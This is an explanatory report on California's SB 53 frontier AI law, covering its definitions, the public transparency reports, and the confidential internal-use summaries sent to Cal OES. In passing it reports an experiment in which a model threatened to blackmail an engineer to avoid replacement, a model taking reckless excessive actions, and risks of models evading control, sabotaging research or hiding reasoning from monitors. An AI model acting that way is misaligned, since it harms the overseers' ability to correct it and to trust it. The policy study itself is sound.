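# California's SB 53: public transparency reports and confidential catastrophic-risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services

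## What does California's law require, and of whom?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to disclose how they handle the risk of disaster, in two main ways. When a company releases such a model, it must publish a transparency report, and a large company's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from that model. A large company must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary that covers only the catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models.

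### Where the law came from

SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down completely and hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that regulation needed firmer evidence. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a study of what the state should do.

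*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) took no position on any bill. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", arguing that because developers know most about their own models, policy should draw on their expertise and have them publish what they know, while giving others the means to check it. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was rebuilding SB 53 on that approach. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

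The findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeat several principles from the report by Bommasani and colleagues almost word for word. The report listed whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and public information sharing as the key instruments of transparency, but the findings omit only third-party evaluation. The bill's binding clauses require a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and how far it involved them with a given model, but do not require it to hire any.

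*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own risk practices and public bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The statute's text develops the first part of this bargain much more fully than the second. Verification relies mostly on incident reports, employee whistleblowers and a ban on misleading statements.

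### Which developers and which models

Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

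The count includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) or other material modification. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold, but another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model. The model's capabilities do not affect whether it qualifies.

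A **frontier developer** is a person, in practice a company, that has trained a frontier model or has begun training one and intends to use that much computing power, so some duties can apply before a model is finished. A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include any entity that controls the developer or shares a controller with it, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group counts the whole group's revenue. An independent start-up that has trained a frontier model but whose revenue doesn't exceed the threshold is an ordinary frontier developer, with lighter duties.

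These thresholds may become outdated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final votes, warned that more efficient training could reduce the computing power needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. To address this, the act requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comment on all three definitions until June 2026. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

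### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Both tracks depend on one defined term. The act uses **catastrophic risk** for a foreseeable, material risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to either of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

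- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or that, had a human done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evading the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it both meets the harm threshold and involves one of three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists the threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which would make the definition far broader.

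The enacted definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. Thousands of small frauds do not qualify, however much they cost in total, because no single incident reaches the threshold. A ransomware attack that a criminal gang directs with a model's help falls outside the cyberattack clause because people supervise the attack. Deepfakes, biased outputs and job losses, which the committee discussed as risks of frontier models, are not catastrophic risks in themselves.

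The act does not count a risk that comes from information already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A separate section excludes loss of equity value, so a crash in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion.

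The exception for public information reflects a recommendation that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took from the California Report. It says policymakers should look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what earlier technologies already made possible. In the committee's example, a search engine might lead someone to material about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could combine that material and guide the user through making a new pathogen.

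### Release, internal use and the system card

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. To **deploy** a model means to give a third party access to use, modify or copy it, or to combine it with other software. Selling access to a model counts, and so does posting its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) for anyone to download. Giving a third party access primarily to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so a company can send an unreleased model to outside testers without publishing a report. Use by the company's own staff does not count either, because no third party gets access.

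The act does not define "internal use", the phrase that determines which risks the confidential summaries must cover. Its ordinary meaning would include a company's engineers running a model to write software or conduct research, but the text leaves open whether it includes use by contractors or affiliates. The phrase is also not limited to unreleased models, so a company that sells a model and also uses it internally may have to publish a transparency report and submit a confidential summary covering the same model.

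Before the law required public reporting, developers already commonly published a **system card**, also called a model card, with major releases. It describes the model's capabilities, the tests it underwent and its safeguards. One card that the committee cited, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes an experiment in which researchers let the model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The committee complained that the cards varied widely in detail and depth, which could make some models look safer than others only because of how their developers wrote about them. SB 53 allows a developer to include its transparency report in a system card.

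### The five channels

Cal OES is an unusual recipient for documents about AI because it ordinarily plans for disasters and coordinates the response to them. The Assembly Committee on Emergency Management's *AB 2472* (2026), an analysis of a bill on disaster planning, refers to four catastrophe plans that the agency already maintains and three proposed ones, which would cover wildfires where housing meets wildland, pandemics, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents. The agency's California Cybersecurity Integration Center hosts a secure portal for SB 53. The portal accepts both internal-use summaries and reports of critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. There are four kinds of critical safety incident, including a loss of control of a model in which someone is hurt.

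The transparency report and the internal-use summary are two of five channels. A third is the **frontier AI framework**, a large developer's published protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risk. Another carries reports from covered employees, the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The table also refers to the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request records that state and local agencies hold.

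| Channel | Who files | When | Who receives it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Standing document; review at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public, on the developer's website | Yes, with permitted redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, on the developer's website | Yes, with permitted redactions |
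| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives Cal OES in writing | Cal OES | No; exempt from the Public Records Act |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers must file; members of the public may | Developers: within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | No; exempt from the Public Records Act. From 2027 Cal OES sends anonymised, aggregated information to the legislature and governor each year |
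| Covered-employee report | Covered employees of any frontier developer | When they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with the relevant authority | No; exempt from the Public Records Act. From 2027 the Attorney General sends anonymised, aggregated information to the legislature and governor each year |

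The published framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents. Another of the ten is catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the mechanisms meant to oversee it. The public can read how a large developer plans to assess the dangers of using its models internally, but the summary of what it found goes only to Cal OES.

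A developer's obligations also depend on its size. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not have to publish a framework or submit an internal-use summary, and its transparency report can be limited to basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

### The penalty

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The penalty applies to any failure to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the act requires, which includes the published framework and transparency report and the internal-use summary sent to Cal OES. A developer that sends a deficient summary therefore risks the same maximum penalty as one that releases a model without a public report.

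The same maximum penalty applies if a large developer fails to report a critical safety incident, departs from its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Much of the law's effect depends on the framework provision, because the act prescribes no particular safety standard. A company writes its own protocols and is then liable for failing to follow them, which also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

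The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Late amendments reduced it from $10 million. Penalties for separate violations can add up, but the penalty for any single missing document is a modest deterrent.

Section 22757.15 sets penalties only for large frontier developers. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the section sets no penalty if it fails to do so. The whistleblower provisions apply to frontier developers of any size. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court may award attorney's fees if the employee wins.

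## What must a developer publish when it releases a model?

Section 22757.12(c) lists eleven items for a transparency report. Every frontier developer must publish seven basic facts about the model. Large frontier developers must add four summaries, which are the only part of the report that must address catastrophic risk.

### Seven facts from every developer

The basic facts are:

- the developer's website
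- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text, images or audio
- its intended uses
- any restrictions or conditions that generally apply to its use

A company could copy most of this information from a product page, and none of it requires testing the model. The conditions of use it must publish are only the general ones, such as a ban on weapons work in the terms of service, so it can keep a special condition in one customer's contract private. The developer must provide a way to contact it, but does not have to reply.

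A client note from the law firm O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), describes these reports as containing information about the model's capabilities. The only such information the statute lists is the model's languages and kinds of output. A start-up below the revenue threshold could therefore publish a complete report without saying whether it had ever examined the model for danger.

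### Four summaries from large developers

A large frontier developer must also summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk from the model that it conducted under its frontier AI framework
- what it found
- how large a part third-party evaluators played
- other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model

These items tie the report to the developer's own framework. If the framework calls for a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help, the report must summarise that trial, but a summary of a multiple-choice test on virology is enough if that is all the framework calls for. Safeguards have no item of their own, so they appear only as "other steps", and only if the framework calls for them.

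A company's transparency report need not include research done outside its framework. This fits poorly with one of the law's purposes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recalled that tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and it presented transparency reports as a way to prevent the same thing in AI. If a company makes an alarming discovery in an unplanned experiment, subdivision (c) does not require the company to report it, although the ban on misleading statements limits what the company can claim while it withholds the discovery.

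An earlier draft required much more. According to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large developers would have had to publish the results of their risk assessments, not just summaries, and the results of assessments by outside contractors. They would also have had to state how long those contractors had access to the model before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer placed on their work or disclosures. Under the enacted text, a company that used no outside evaluator can simply say so, and a company that did use one can report this without revealing, for example, that the evaluator had the model for three days and signed a non-disclosure agreement.

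The July draft would also have required a developer releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk to explain why it was going ahead, how it had reached the decision and what weaknesses its assessments had. The final law dropped this requirement and does not forbid such a release. The main constraint is the developer's own framework, which it must follow.

The act does not define "summary" or set a minimum length, a required test or a common format. In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but subdivision (c) makes reporting mandatory without standardising it. The subdivision only encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Two companies can use different tests and thresholds and each report that its model reached no dangerous threshold, so a reader may have no way to compare the results.

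Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes slightly firmer wording, under which developers would summarise their testing and evaluation procedures as well as the results. Readers could then see how a company reached its conclusion, though the company would still choose the tests.

The wording is also unclear about which assessments must be made public, because a framework covers internal use as well as release. Suppose a developer tests whether a model it is about to sell could sabotage its own engineers' work. Read literally, the first item covers that test, because it is an assessment of catastrophic risk from the model under the framework. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis listed the removal of internal-use assessments from public disclosure among the bill's late changes. On that reading, the developer must give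 a summary of the test only to Cal OES, though it may also publish the findings.

### When the duty begins

A developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model, so posting it at launch is enough. The developer doesn't have to give the public or the state time to read it in advance, and no official has to approve it.

The duty also ends at launch. If outside researchers discover a month later that the model gives expert help with a pathogen, subdivision (c) does not require the developer to revise the report. The developer must publish a new report only when it releases another new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers need not publish reports for models already on the market when the law took effect in January 2026 until they substantially modify them.

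A large developer decides for itself what counts as a substantial modification, and its framework must describe how it does so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, provides for lighter evaluations at certain "trigger points", including the release of an updated model. It also commits the company to updating its model reports if, for example, further training materially changes a model's capabilities, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) presented the framework in May as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements, but it contains no express test for a substantial modification under SB 53, so a reader could not use it to predict which updates will lead to a new report under that law. The act also sets no test for smaller frontier developers, which do not need a framework.

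### Hard cases

If a developer offers a model only to twenty banks and security firms, this is deployment, because the firms are third parties using the model. The developer must put a report on its public website, even though the public cannot use the model.

A developer does not have to publish a report if it gives firms access to a model primarily so they can evaluate it or help develop it. Many early releases combine testing with ordinary use, since customers do real work with a preview version and send back comments on its faults. The act does not explain how to identify the primary purpose. The developer makes the first judgement and has a reason to call the arrangement testing, since that avoids the report. The Attorney General could dispute that label in court, but would first have to learn that the arrangement existed.

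A federal agency is also a third party, so giving it a model to use ordinarily counts as deployment. However, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A contract that forbids the developer from disclosing the model would probably override the duty to publish.

The act does not explain how to tell a new model from a modified version of an existing one. If a company gives version 4 of its frontier model a little more training and sells the result as version 4.1, that version is also a frontier model, however small the change, because the computing threshold counts all the earlier training too. Version 4.1 needs a report if it is a new model, but if it is a modified version of the old one, it needs a report only if the modification is substantial. The version number does not determine which it is. The act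 also does not address a series of small updates, none of them substantial alone, that together leave customers with a very different model from the one in the original report.

A change in safeguards raises a similar problem. A developer might switch off a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents without changing the model's weights. The danger to the public could rise sharply, but it is debatable whether the developer has modified the model or only the software around it. A careful framework would specify whether such a change counts as modifying the model.

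When an unaffiliated party substantially modifies a model, the original developer is probably not responsible for the modified version, because it is not the one deploying it. In a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked legislators to state this explicitly, but the legislature did not. The company that modified the model may not have to publish a report either, because fine-tuning someone else's model usually takes far too little computing power to make a company a frontier developer. An outsider could therefore remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable frontier model and release the result without anyone having to publish a report on it.

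A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, regardless of the model's capabilities or how heavily staff rely on it. The committee acknowledged this limit, noting that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. If the developer later sells the model, it must publish a report then.

### Publishing the report inside a system card

A developer can publish the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card, instead of writing a separate one. The act treats this as complying with the relevant paragraph.

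This rule concerns where the information appears. A card that describes dozens of tests but omits third-party involvement still lacks a required item, and publishing a card does not excuse a false statement in it. The developer does not have to label the passages that address each item, so a reader may need to search a long technical document for them.

Anthropic, which supported the bill, argues that SB 53 makes a voluntary practice mandatory, so companies cannot quietly abandon it as models become more capable or competition intensifies. This is true only of the eleven items, since a company could replace a long card with a two-page one that covers them and still comply. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise counts the removal of testing disclosure requirements among the ways SB 53 is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed.

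### What a developer may black out

Subdivision (f) lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to comply with the section, which are the transparency report and, for large developers, the framework. Redactions must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

For each redaction, the developer must state in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For example, it might write that it removed the name of a pathogen and two steps of a procedure because they could help someone make a weapon. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

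The three business groups opposed the duty to justify redactions, arguing that the law should instead exempt secret and proprietary information from disclosure. The legislature kept the duty but gave officials no express right to see the redacted text. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text, but the Attorney General would have to obtain it through a lawsuit or powers in other laws.

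The redaction rule may matter less than it seems, because the report consists of summaries. A developer must explain any paragraph it redacts, but it doesn't have to explain information it left out when writing the summary.

Subdivision (f) applies only when a developer "publishes" a document. Submitting a summary to Cal OES in confidence is not publishing it, so the wording does not support Goodwin's statement that companies may also redact those summaries. No other clause in the act gives developers a right to redact them.

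### False and misleading statements

Subdivision (e) prohibits any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks its models pose or about how it manages those risks. It also prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework.

The bans appear to cover interviews, blog posts and the confidential summaries as well as the transparency report, because they are not limited to published documents. They do not cover every error in a report. A false claim that a model supports Welsh, for example, is not a statement about catastrophic risk, though it could make the report deficient.

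A late amendment added an exception for statements that a developer made both in good faith and reasonably in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a test result without noticing that the test had crashed may have acted in good faith but not reasonably. Making a plausible claim while knowing it is untrue is not acting in good faith.

A vague safety framework makes the exception easier to invoke, because the company can more easily defend a claim of compliance as a reasonable reading of its own rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its safety framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

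Enforcement also requires someone to discover the false statement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is largely correct for the transparency report, where a false test result can look exactly like a true one, particularly in a short summary.

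The ban could also discourage candour. In the comments on an online explainer, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one reader argued that companies now have a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since they can't make a false statement if they say nothing. Another pointed to the good-faith exception and guessed that bad faith would be hard to prove in court. The explainer's author replied that companies can't stay completely silent, because the law also requires them to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The first reader accepted that, but maintained that the incentive remains for interviews and blog posts, where no law requires a company to say anything. Both points seem right. The same incentive also applies within the report, since a company can choose how much to say there.

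### Two reports on one model

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model called Larch. The developer's framework requires the company to assess three dangers: help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of human control.

For the biological assessment, the company asks 60 people without laboratory training to plan a procedure. Half use Larch and half use a search engine. The Larch group gets 34 per cent of the steps right and the search group 27 per cent, a gain of 7 percentage points, which is below the framework's danger threshold of 20. Larch also stays below the thresholds for the other two dangers. An outside evaluator has access for six days and tests only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

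The company could write either of these reports:

| Required item | Thin report | Rich report | Does the thin report meet the item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website and contact route | A web address and an email address | The same, with a separate address for safety concerns | Yes |
| Release date, languages and kinds of output | One line each | The same, with notes on weaker languages | Yes |
| Intended uses and general restrictions | "General assistance"; a link to the terms of use | Examples of suitable and forbidden uses | Arguably; the restrictions are on the linked page |
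| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Names the three dangers assessed | Describes each test, its participants and its threshold | Arguably; the act sets no level of detail |
| Results | "Larch reached no threshold" | Gives the scores, the 7-point gain and the margin of error | Arguably, for the same reason |
| Third-party involvement | "An outside evaluator took part in one assessment" | Names the evaluator and states the six-day limit and what it tested | Yes, if one assessment out of three conveys the extent |
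| Other steps under the framework | "Our safety committee approved the release" | Describes the filters, the monitoring of accounts and the committee's reasons | Only if the framework required no other significant step |

Both reports are arguably lawful. The thin one would break the law if it left out the outside evaluator, because the act requires the developer to disclose the extent of third-party involvement. It would also break the law if the company had skipped the biological test, because "Larch reached no threshold" would imply a result that did not exist. The case would be harder if the outside evaluator had warned that six days were too few to rule out dangerous cyber capabilities. The thin report's sentence about results would still be literally true, but the Attorney General could argue that it misled readers by omitting the warning.

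The rich report takes more work to write and carries more legal risk. If the company redacts the name of the pathogen used in the biological test, it must explain the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. Each additional figure could also turn out to be false, although the good-faith exception protects reasonable mistakes. SB 53 encourages companies to follow best practice but does not reward the extra detail, so a company that writes the rich report will usually have other reasons, such as its reputation or its customers' demands. Someone who read only the thin report would not learn that Larch was about a third of the way to the biological threshold, or that no outsider had checked that figure.

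## What must a developer send to the state in confidence?

When a large frontier developer assesses the catastrophic risk of using its frontier models internally, section 22757.12(d) requires it to send Cal OES a summary of the assessment. The developer files quarterly unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. The summary can cover models that have no public transparency report, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

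### Why internal use is a risk of its own

A company's staff usually get its most capable model before anyone else. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. While a model is used only internally, customers, journalists and independent researchers cannot find its faults and publicise them.

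Internal models also tend to have more access than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but an internal agent may be able to edit the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because they lack the public product's safeguards. Researchers need these versions to measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon, but a malicious employee could use them to build one.

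The concern is greatest when the internal work is AI research. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper cited an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was generating about 90 per cent of the company's code. A model that writes so much of the code could corrupt the code or data used to train its successor, and the damage could carry over into later models before anyone noticed. Delaney and colleagues say that a company may hesitate to sell a model that greatly speeds up research, because its competitors would benefit too, so its most powerful system might stay internal for longer.

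The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as the company's most capable frontier model to date. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners but decided against general release, reasoning that wide availability would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. The company's own staff had been using an early version since 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

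They also used it heavily. An online post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had proved so reliable that staff often gave it more freedom than earlier models and checked on it less. On rare occasions it took reckless, excessive measures to finish a difficult task. The passage illustrates why internal risk can grow even as a model improves, since people supervise a reliable model less closely and are therefore less likely to catch a rare failure. Nothing it describes comes close to SB 53's harm threshold.

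### The duty, phrase by phrase

Subdivision (d) requires large developers to send "a summary", but the act does not define the word, set a length or list any contents. A large developer's public transparency report must cover the results of its assessments and the extent of third-party involvement, while subdivision (d) mentions neither. The confidential document therefore has fewer required contents than the public one, although confidentiality would have made it safer to require more.

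Kwon and Casper note that Cal OES also receives no underlying evaluation data and cannot independently verify what companies send. Suppose a company runs forty tests of whether a model can switch off the software that monitors it. The company could send one page stating that it found no significant risk. A false statement would breach the ban on misleading statements, but Cal OES could not tell from the page that it was false.

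The phrase "of any assessment" makes subdivision (d) broader in one respect than the public duty. The transparency report covers only assessments that a developer conducts under its frontier AI framework, but subdivision (d) has no such limit. If an unplanned experiment reveals that an internal agent could evade control and cause a disaster, the developer should summarise the experiment for Cal OES even if the framework didn't require it. The act doesn't specify how formal an assessment must be. A week of structured testing clearly qualifies, but an engineer's worried message to a colleague probably doesn't.

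The word "any" also means that a developer that carries out no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarise, and the act does not require it to tell Cal OES so. If no summary arrives, the agency may not know whether the company had nothing to report or failed to file.

An assessment "of catastrophic risk" probably includes a test that found no material risk. Section 22757.13(b), which requires Cal OES to set up the filing system, refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", and that wording covers tests whatever their result. A developer could argue that a test that found no material risk doesn't count, because a catastrophic risk must be material, but the wording of section 22757.13(b) makes that argument weak.

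Subdivision (d) covers only catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of a model, meaning use inside the company, although such risk can also come from developing, storing or deploying a model. The risk of hackers copying a model's weights from a server comes from storage, so it would arguably fall outside the summary. If the model could copy out its own weights while working for the company's engineers, that risk would come from internal use.

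The act leaves "internal use" undefined, and researchers define it differently. Kwon and Casper limit it to systems available only within the company that developed them. Delaney and colleagues also include internal versions of released models that have stronger capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest definition, which includes any model that does privileged work such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can buy it.

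If a company's engineers write training code with the same model the company sells, Kwon and Casper's definition would exclude that use, while Charnock and colleagues' would include it. Including it fits SB 53's wording better, because that wording is not limited to unreleased models.

A developer must send Cal OES its catastrophic-risk summaries "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule." To use a different schedule, it must tell the agency in writing, but it does not need approval. It might choose to file every six months, or each time staff start using a new model. If it chose to file every two years, the Attorney General could sue, and a court would have to decide whether that schedule was reasonable.

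The sentence ends "with written updates, as appropriate", which could mean updates to either the schedule or the summaries. If it means the summaries, a developer would sometimes have to write to Cal OES between filings. But Kwon and Casper observe that the act does not define which changes to a system would require this. The omission matters because internal systems change continuously. An agent might gain access to one more database each week and be far more dangerous by the end of the quarter, even though no single change seemed worth reporting.

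### Does the act require an assessment at all?

Subdivision (d) requires summaries of whatever assessments exist, but it does not require the developer to carry one out. Any duty to do so must come from the developer's own framework.

Section 22757.12(a)(10) requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Under paragraph (a)(4), it must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Subdivision (a) also requires the developer to implement and comply with the framework it publishes.

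Together these clauses can create a binding duty. If a company promises in its framework to test every new model for sabotage before staff use it widely, skipping the test would breach the framework, and running it but never reporting it to Cal OES would breach subdivision (d).

How much this duty requires depends on what the developer promises. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework, and the law does not define "extensively". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the disclosures as explaining "whether and how" developers assess catastrophic risk, which suggests that a company could lawfully say it does not. The statute's wording is somewhat stricter, since it is hard to describe an approach to assessing a risk without assessing it, but a company could still promise very little, such as one brief review a year.

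Companies' practices varied widely shortly before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers in late 2025 how much safety testing they required before broad internal use. One reported no formal requirements, and another said it required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI said it would require extra safeguards during development for models that had reached, or were forecast to reach, the "Critical" level of its safety framework, and that it had no such models.

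If a developer's framework required internal-use assessments only at a level that no model had yet reached, the developer could comply fully and have nothing to send. A developer that assesses internal use often must write more summaries, and the Attorney General might later challenge the statements in any of them. The act therefore gives companies a mild incentive to assess internal use less.

### What a good summary would contain

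Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to fill this gap. California's law requires only a summary of any assessment, so they overstate it when they say it requires reports on safeguards and remaining risks. Their proposals are voluntary and deliberately go beyond the legal minimum in several respects.

They recommend that a company make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the internal system is acceptably safe. The company need only show that using the model internally adds little danger beyond what publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose. The argument should separately address the risk that the model misbehaves on its own and the risk that an insider misuses or steals it. For each, the company should examine means, motive and opportunity.

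| | The model misbehaves | An insider misuses or steals the model |
|---|---|---|
| Means: could it happen? | Scores on difficult coding and AI research tasks; whether the model can hide its reasoning | How much more the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive: is anyone or anything inclined to do it? | Tests in which the model seems to have an unwatched chance to misbehave; records of cheating and unauthorised actions | Background checks; breaches of security rules; the number of staff flagged as possible risks |
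| Opportunity: would anyone stop it? | What the model can change without human review; how often monitoring catches known bad behaviour | How many people have each level of access; whether the company logs their use; which actions need a second person's approval |

Evidence about means is likely to go out of date first. The claim that a model is not capable enough to sabotage the company's research may be true in January and false by June. Arguments about opportunity last longer if the company keeps testing its own controls by attacking them. According to the guide, motive will probably matter most in the end, because a very capable model with wide access could eventually defeat most controls. Motive is also the hardest to measure, since models sometimes behave well only because they are being tested.

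Numbers would make such a summary much more useful. Cal OES would learn almost nothing from the statement "We monitor internal agents." If a company reported that its monitors caught 93 of 100 staged acts of sabotage, the agency would know that they missed roughly one in fourteen and could check next quarter whether that rate had improved. Charnock and colleagues suggest other measures, including how long agents work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

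Delaney and colleagues also want each report to give the strongest arguments against its conclusion, state how uncertain it is and explain any missing evidence. They would put the material on insiders in a separate confidential annex, because a list of access rules and monitoring methods could help a dishonest employee get around them. They consider the material on model misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary. SB 53 instead exempts the whole internal-use summary from the Public Records Act.

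Some of the guide's recommendations are broader in subject than SB 53, as well as more detailed. The guide treats sabotage of AI research as a serious harm in itself, while the act covers it only if it creates a catastrophic risk as the statute narrowly defines it. A developer could decide that a model covertly sabotaging safety experiments doesn't meet that definition, and leave it out.

### When the summary arrives

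Suppose a large developer files at the end of each calendar quarter. Its staff start using a new model on 5 January, and the company releases it on 20 March with a transparency report. The internal-use summary is due on 31 March.

Cal OES would then receive the confidential document 11 days after the public report and 85 days after internal use began. The agency might have known nothing about the model while only the company's staff had it. The summary could still be useful, because staff may keep using the model with wider access than customers get, but it would come too late to warn the state before the release.

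The outcome depends heavily on the schedule:

| Filing rule | Summary arrives | Days after internal use began | Compared with the release on 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of each quarter | 31 March | 85 | 11 days after |
| End of each half-year | 30 June | 176 | 102 days after |
| Within 14 days of a major increase in internal risk | 19 January | 14 | 60 days before |

Delaney and colleagues propose the 14-day rule. They would require a full new report whenever a change seriously undermines the previous safety case, such as when staff start using a much more capable model. Quarterly reports would continue, to catch small changes that add up to a large one. SB 53 allows a developer to adopt such a schedule but does not require it.

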